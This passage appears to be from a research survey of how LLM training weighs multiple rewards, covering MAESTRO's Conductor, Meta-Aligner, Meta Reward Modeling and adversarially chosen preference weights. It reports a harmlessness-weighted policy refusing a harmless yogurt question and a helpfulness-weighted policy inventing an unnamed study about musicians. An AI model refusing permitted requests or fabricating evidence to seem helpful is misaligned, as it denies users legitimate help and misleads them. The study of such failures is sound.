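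That is true when all the responses in a group share the same weights. If the Conductor chose format for all four responses in the example, it would gain nothing. But MAESTRO chooses separately for each response, so one choice can gain what another loses.

The situation resembles a class graded on a curve in which each student chooses which of two exams counts toward their own grade. Each student does better by picking the easy exam, whatever the others do, but if everyone picks it, nobody gains from it.

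In the first of two further replies, Zhao and colleagues argue that a noisy reward produces advantages that correlate poorly with the policy's real improvement, and they expect this to count against the reward. But the Conductor learns only from advantages, which GRPO computes before the policy changes.

In the example, format won by giving the worst response a high advantage, because the update's only measure of a better response is the reward that the Conductor chose. This contradicts the other reply, which is that separate choices make sets of weights compete, so a set succeeds only if it gives better responses higher advantages.

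### The weights the Conductor learned

Zhao and colleagues report that on SS-GEN, the Conductor gave the most weight to entropy, a moderate weight to preference and little to likelihood. On WebInstruct, likelihood dominated. Both patterns appeared early in training and then remained stable. If the objection above were right, format should have dominated instead once the policy had learned it.

The weights also look sensible given the other results. With Qwen3-8B, training mainly on likelihood gave the worst score of any GRPO method on SS-GEN, 77.8%, but beat equal weights on WebInstruct by 8 points. The Conductor gave likelihood little weight on SS-GEN and a lot on WebInstruct. So the example identifies a flaw in the learning signal but doesn't predict which weights the Conductor learns.

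One possible reason is that many responses failed the format check early in training. If only a third passed, the format reward would average 0.33, while a reward based on ranks from 0 to 1 would average 0.5. The Conductor may also have had too few updates to drift towards format, since the plotted weights cover about 200 training steps, or roughly 67 updates on WebInstruct and 33 on SS-GEN.

Neither reason explains why the Conductor favoured entropy on one dataset and likelihood on the other. MAESTRO ranks both rewards within the group, so they should have the same average, and neither is easier to earn. The difference may come from the hidden state, which includes the response. If the Conductor can predict which responses will rank high on likelihood, it can choose likelihood for those and another reward for the rest. It would then favour the rewards it can predict best, which may not be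 the ones that matter most for the task. The learning signal may also work better in practice than the example suggests, for reasons nobody has identified.

### Experiments that could decide

Adding a sixth reward that is always 1 would be a simple test of the learning signal. This reward contains no information about quality, so a sound method should learn to give it as little weight as possible. If high advantages mainly indicate that a reward is easy to earn, the Conductor should instead give it more and more weight, because no other reward can exceed 1. Zhao and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could run this test.

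Whether prompts need their own weights is a separate question. To test this, researchers could record the Conductor's average weights on each dataset, then train new policies with those averages fixed from the start. They could also shuffle the Conductor's weights among the prompts in a dataset, which would preserve the variation in the weights but break their link to the prompts. Each version would need several training runs, given how far apart the two controls were, and at least some of the answers should be checkable by a rule.

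If MAESTRO still outperformed the fixed averages, the Conductor would have learned something about individual prompts. If the two performed equally well, one set of weights per dataset would be enough, and developers would need the Conductor only to find those weights.

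## Weights inferred from the task and weights chosen by people

Such experiments could show which weights lead to more correct answers, but not which weights are right when people want different things. A weight can be an estimate of what a task requires, such as how much a good proof depends on rigour, and evidence can correct it if it is wrong. A weight can also reflect what someone values, such as how much they are willing to read to get a complete answer. Training data can show that people have such preferences, but it can't determine whose should count.

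### A proof, a medical question and two users

Suppose a judge scores proofs for rigour and style. An elegant proof with a gap gets 0.3 for rigour and 0.9 for style, and a clumsy but valid one gets 1 and 0.3. The elegant proof wins by 0.72 to 0.51 if style has a weight of 0.7 and rigour 0.3, but loses by 0.79 to 0.48 if the weights are swapped. Favouring style is a mistake here, because a proof with a gap doesn't prove its theorem. A developer could discover the mistake by running the policy's proofs through a proof checker.

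The ibuprofen question is partly about facts and partly about values. Suppose that for every 10,000 people who ask, a cautious answer prevents two stomach bleeds and leads 100 people to go without a painkiller they could safely have taken. Researchers could measure both numbers, but someone would still have to decide how many people should go without relief to prevent one bleed, and a patient and a health authority might disagree about that.

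Now suppose two people send exactly the same question. One gives completeness a weight of 0.9 and readability 0.1, and the other does the reverse. With the scores from the earlier example, the leaflet, the single line and the summary are worth this much to each person:

| What they receive | Value to the person who wants completeness | Value to the person who wants readability |
|---|---|---|
| Both get the leaflet | 0.9 | 0.1 |
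| Both get the single line | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Both get the summary | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Each gets the response they prefer | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A network that reads only the prompt gives the same weights for both people, so it cannot reliably produce the last row, however well developers train it. More preference data would not help. If half of all labellers prefer the leaflet and half the single line, a Bradley-Terry model gives the two responses equal scores. If 70% prefer the single line, it scores that response 0.85 higher, which reflects the majority's preference but does not show that the other 30% are wrong.

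### Predicting weights from the prompt

The main argument for inferring weights is that users seldom state them and expect a model to adapt anyway, as Agnihotri and colleagues observe. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Preference Orchestrator* that users often struggle to say what the weights should be, for example how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness in advice on a sensitive political topic. They train a small network to predict weights from the prompt. Developers can use the predicted weights during training and as a default for users who state none.

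The network needs target weights to learn from. Liu and colleagues take them from responses that people preferred, on the theory that such a response already strikes a good balance. They score it with every reward model and turn the scores r_k into weights:

w_k = exp(r_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j / τ)

A high score on an objective doesn't show that the objective mattered to the choice. Suppose the preferred response scores 2 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness, while the rejected one scores 2 and −1. Of these two objectives, only helpfulness can explain the choice. With τ = 1, the formula still gives harmlessness a weight of 0.73, because it uses only the preferred response's scores. Like the Conductor's learning signal, it can favour an objective merely because high scores on it are easy to get.

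Some of the same researchers later tested a similar use of the formula. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, train a weight network together with the policy. The process repeats four steps:

1. The network reads a prompt and proposes weights, and the policy writes a response based on both.
2. Reward models score the responses, and the method keeps the best 70%.
3. The policy learns to make the kept responses more probable under the proposed weights.
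4. The network adjusts its weights to make those responses more probable still. A second term, with half the influence, pulls the weights towards the ones the formula above gives for the policy's own responses.

*Preference Orchestrator* also tested taking weights directly from the formula, without the network, and the policy did worse than with random weights. This is evidence against taking weights directly from reward scores, although the paper uses responses that people chose, not the policy's own.

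Step 4 has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues write that it encourages weights that are "easy" for the current policy to use. Such weights may not suit the task or the person asking.

The researchers tested Meta-Aligner on summaries and general assistance, using 2,000 test prompts, and plotted the average rewards for each setting of the weights. Meta-Aligner's curves lay outside those of its competitors on harmlessness against helpfulness and on helpfulness against humour. On two measures of summary quality, it roughly tied with Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in the requested proportions. The researchers supplied the weights in these tests, so the curves show how well the policy follows weights but not whether the network infers good ones.

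The policy's design also limits what the weights can do. Meta-Aligner turns them into a vector g(w) and adds it to the hidden state h just before the output layer W, which scores every possible next token:

W(h + g(w)) = Wh + Wg(w)

For given weights, the last term adds the same bonus or penalty to a token's score at every position in every response. A bonus for "sorry" can be enough to cause a refusal when one was already likely, but it is just as large after a harmless question as after a dangerous one.

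### Learning one person's weights

The two people with the ibuprofen question could get different answers if the system learned from their past choices. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, propose a method for this called Meta Reward Modeling. It represents the reward for user i as a weighted mix of base rewards φ that all users share:

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_iK φ_K(x, y)

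The researchers use two base rewards, so each person needs only two weights. Every user starts with the same weights, and one training step on a few of that user's choices personalises the weights. Meta-learning then adjusts the shared starting weights and the base rewards so that the model predicts the user's other choices better after this personalising step. Meta-learning gives extra influence to users whose choices the model still predicts badly.

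Suppose the base rewards measure detail and brevity, and both weights start at 0.5. A new user prefers a response that scores 0.2 for detail and 0.9 for brevity to one that scores 0.9 and 0.3. The starting weights rank the preferred response lower, with a total of 0.55 against 0.60. One step with a step size of 1 changes the weights to 0.14 and 0.81, and the preferred response then ranks higher, with 0.76 against 0.37.

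Cai and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models. They used data from 1,287 people, with about six conversations each, and left half of the people out of the main training. The method predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, against 64.4% for a Bradley-Terry model that treats everyone alike. It scored 64.9% with the older Skywork model that most competitors used to process the text, so nearly half of its lead over the Bradley-Terry model may come from the newer Skywork model. On Reddit summaries, where 40 annotators had each labelled far more pairs, it scored 69.6%, against 68.3% for the best competitor.

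Knowing what people generally like therefore raised accuracy on PRISM 14 points above guessing, and knowing the individual added about one more point. For the tenth of users with the least accurate predictions, accuracy was only 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. This is partly due to chance, since each person had few test choices and the worst tenth will include people with unlucky results. The researchers did not train a policy with these rewards. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the policy itself, which learns to infer a user's reward from a few labelled preferences.

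Larger models have not solved the problem either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge what individual users prefer. The best frontier model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in all three domains, and a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version in each.

Given such error rates, a system should at least keep track of how unsure it is. *Learning What Matters Now* (2026) treats the weights as hidden and changing with circumstances, and updates a belief about them as evidence arrives. This worked better than fixed weights after objectives changed suddenly in queueing, maze and control tasks, none of which involved language models. In a chat, an unsure system could also resolve ambiguity by asking the user, as Cai and colleagues suggest.

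### Policies that accept stated weights

Other researchers train one policy to follow whatever weights the user states. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights at the start of the prompt. During training, the policy maximises the weighted sum of its rewards and is penalised if its average rewards stray too far from the weights. The paper illustrates the need for the penalty with a simulated fisherman who can fish or gather wood. Policies trained only on a weighted sum mostly settled on one activity, just as the policy in the ibuprofen example switched between the leaflet and the single line.

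The penalty makes each weight partly a target for the corresponding average reward. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty is smallest when both average rewards are 0.5, so it can penalize a policy for raising both to 0.9.

With rewards for humour and helpfulness, the method reached a hypervolume of 14.2, compared with 6.8 for the best competitor. With harmlessness and helpfulness, it reached 10.2, compared with 9.3. The order of the results matched the order of the requested weights exactly, but this was also true of separate policies trained for each set of weights. When He and colleagues tried weights that were not in the training set, they saw no obvious decline. Training had covered both extremes and nine points between them, so this tests only whether the policy works at weights between those it was trained on. Reward models scored the responses, with no human evaluation.

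A single policy may also stop responding to the stated weights, because updates for different preferences can interfere with each other. *One Model, Many Goals* (ICLR 2026) addresses this by adapting the policy to each preference separately and then combining the adapted parameters into one shared policy. It replaces the weighted sum with a smooth Tchebycheff reward, and reports better coverage of the Pareto front and better results on preferences not used in training.

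### Training on the preferences a policy serves worst

A policy that follows stated weights must be trained on a selection of them, and an average over that selection can hide failures. Suppose a change to the policy gains one point on 90% of the weights and loses one point on the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8 points, but users whose weights fall in that 10% are worse off.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* lets an adversary choose the weights. The policy reads an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before each prompt. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter α_i per objective. Large parameters produce mostly balanced weights, and small ones produce mostly extreme weights. Before each policy update, the adversary changes every parameter by

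new α_i = α_i × exp(−η g_i)

where η is the step size and g_i estimates how much the policy's weighted score would rise if α_i increased. The adversary thus moves towards weights on which the policy scores badly, and the policy then trains on those weights.

The study compares the lowest weighted score that each method gets across a range of stated weights, averaged over five training runs:

| Method | How it serves different weights | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summaries |
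|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | one policy, weights chosen by the adversary | 0.760 | 1.084 | −0.282 |
| Bone Soups | merges models trained on mixed rewards | 0.407 | 0.665 | −0.184 |
| Panacea | one policy, weights drawn from a fixed distribution | 0.315 | 0.196 | −0.618 |
| Rewarded Soups | merges one model per objective | 0.293 | 0.349 | −0.274 |
| Rewards-in-Context | one model, target scores in the prompt | 0.024 | −0.049 | −0.244 |

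The adversary clearly helps on the two assistant tasks but ranks fourth of five on summaries. The two rewards for summaries are nearly unrelated, which leaves little trade-off for the adversary to affect. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as any competing method. Training a separate policy for each of eleven sets of weights took 102 GPU hours.

No fixed distribution could replace the adversary on both pairs of objectives tested. Mostly balanced weights were the best of three fixed choices for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

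They also rescored the responses with reward models not used in training, and the method still scored higher. In another test, they took a policy trained on one pair of objectives and changed only the instruction, so that it named the other pair. The policy's responses covered four to five times the range that the model had produced from the same instructions before this training.

The table gives the lowest score, but the users with the lowest score are not always the ones treated most unfairly. If a policy scores 0.9 out of a possible 1 under one set of weights and 2 out of a possible 3 under another, the first score is lower, but users with the second set of weights lose more, because their score is 1 below the best possible rather than 0.1.

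### What a stated weight buys

In the same study, policies set to put most weight on harmlessness refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model rewarded such refusals, while a different one penalised them. A user who sees the figure of 80% may still not know which responses the developers' reward model scores as harmless.

Putting more weight on helpfulness can also make a policy's evidence less reliable, which few people who ask for more help want. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks whether touring musicians are usually unfaithful. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the policy replied that it did not have enough evidence. With all the weight on helpfulness, it cited an unnamed study that had supposedly found musicians twice as likely to have affairs.

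Stated weights also raise the question of who may set them. A policy that follows every instruction will follow an instruction to give harmlessness no weight, even when the answer could hurt someone other than the user. Cai and colleagues argue that personalised rewards should stay within shared ethical limits. Developers would then have to decide which weights users may change and by how much.

### Who answers for the trade-off

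Inferred weights spare users from setting the weights themselves, which most cannot do well, and can change when the task changes from a proof to a poem without anyone adjusting a setting. Weights inferred from a person's own choices can also reflect that person's wishes. Cai and colleagues warn that this requires data about people's values and habits, and can reinforce their biases. The person may also be unable to check the result. The two base rewards in Meta Reward Modeling have no names, so someone who saw their own weights would not know what the weights referred to.

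Anyone can read a stated weight, object to it and ask for another. If the policy was trained to follow weights, a new instruction is enough to change the balance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* points out that *Preference Orchestrator* predicts only one set of weights for each prompt, which leaves the other trade-offs uncovered. If a user disagrees with the prediction, the policy may have had little training on the alternative.

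The Conductor's weights act only during training, so users of the finished policy cannot see or change them, although Zhao and colleagues did plot them. A teacher might object to the heavy weight on entropy in stories for autistic children, because these readers may need predictable wording. The plot would show the teacher the weight the linear layer assigned, but it would not give a reason for that weight that anyone could defend or withdraw.

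The developers are still responsible for the weights the layer learns, because they chose the five rewards, the training data and the layer's learning rule, and they decide whether to use the resulting policy. He and colleagues describe ordinary alignment as committing to one average preference that developers choose. With a Conductor, developers still impose one policy on every user, even though they didn't choose the weights themselves.

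Developers can combine the two approaches by inferring default weights, showing them to users and letting users change them. *Preference Orchestrator* already lets users replace its default, and He and colleagues suggest a small module that would translate ordinary requests into weights. Hiding the default would do little harm for a proof, because a checker can expose bad weights. But seeing the default for the ibuprofen question would let a doctor or patient object to the balance between caution and directness before relying on the answer.
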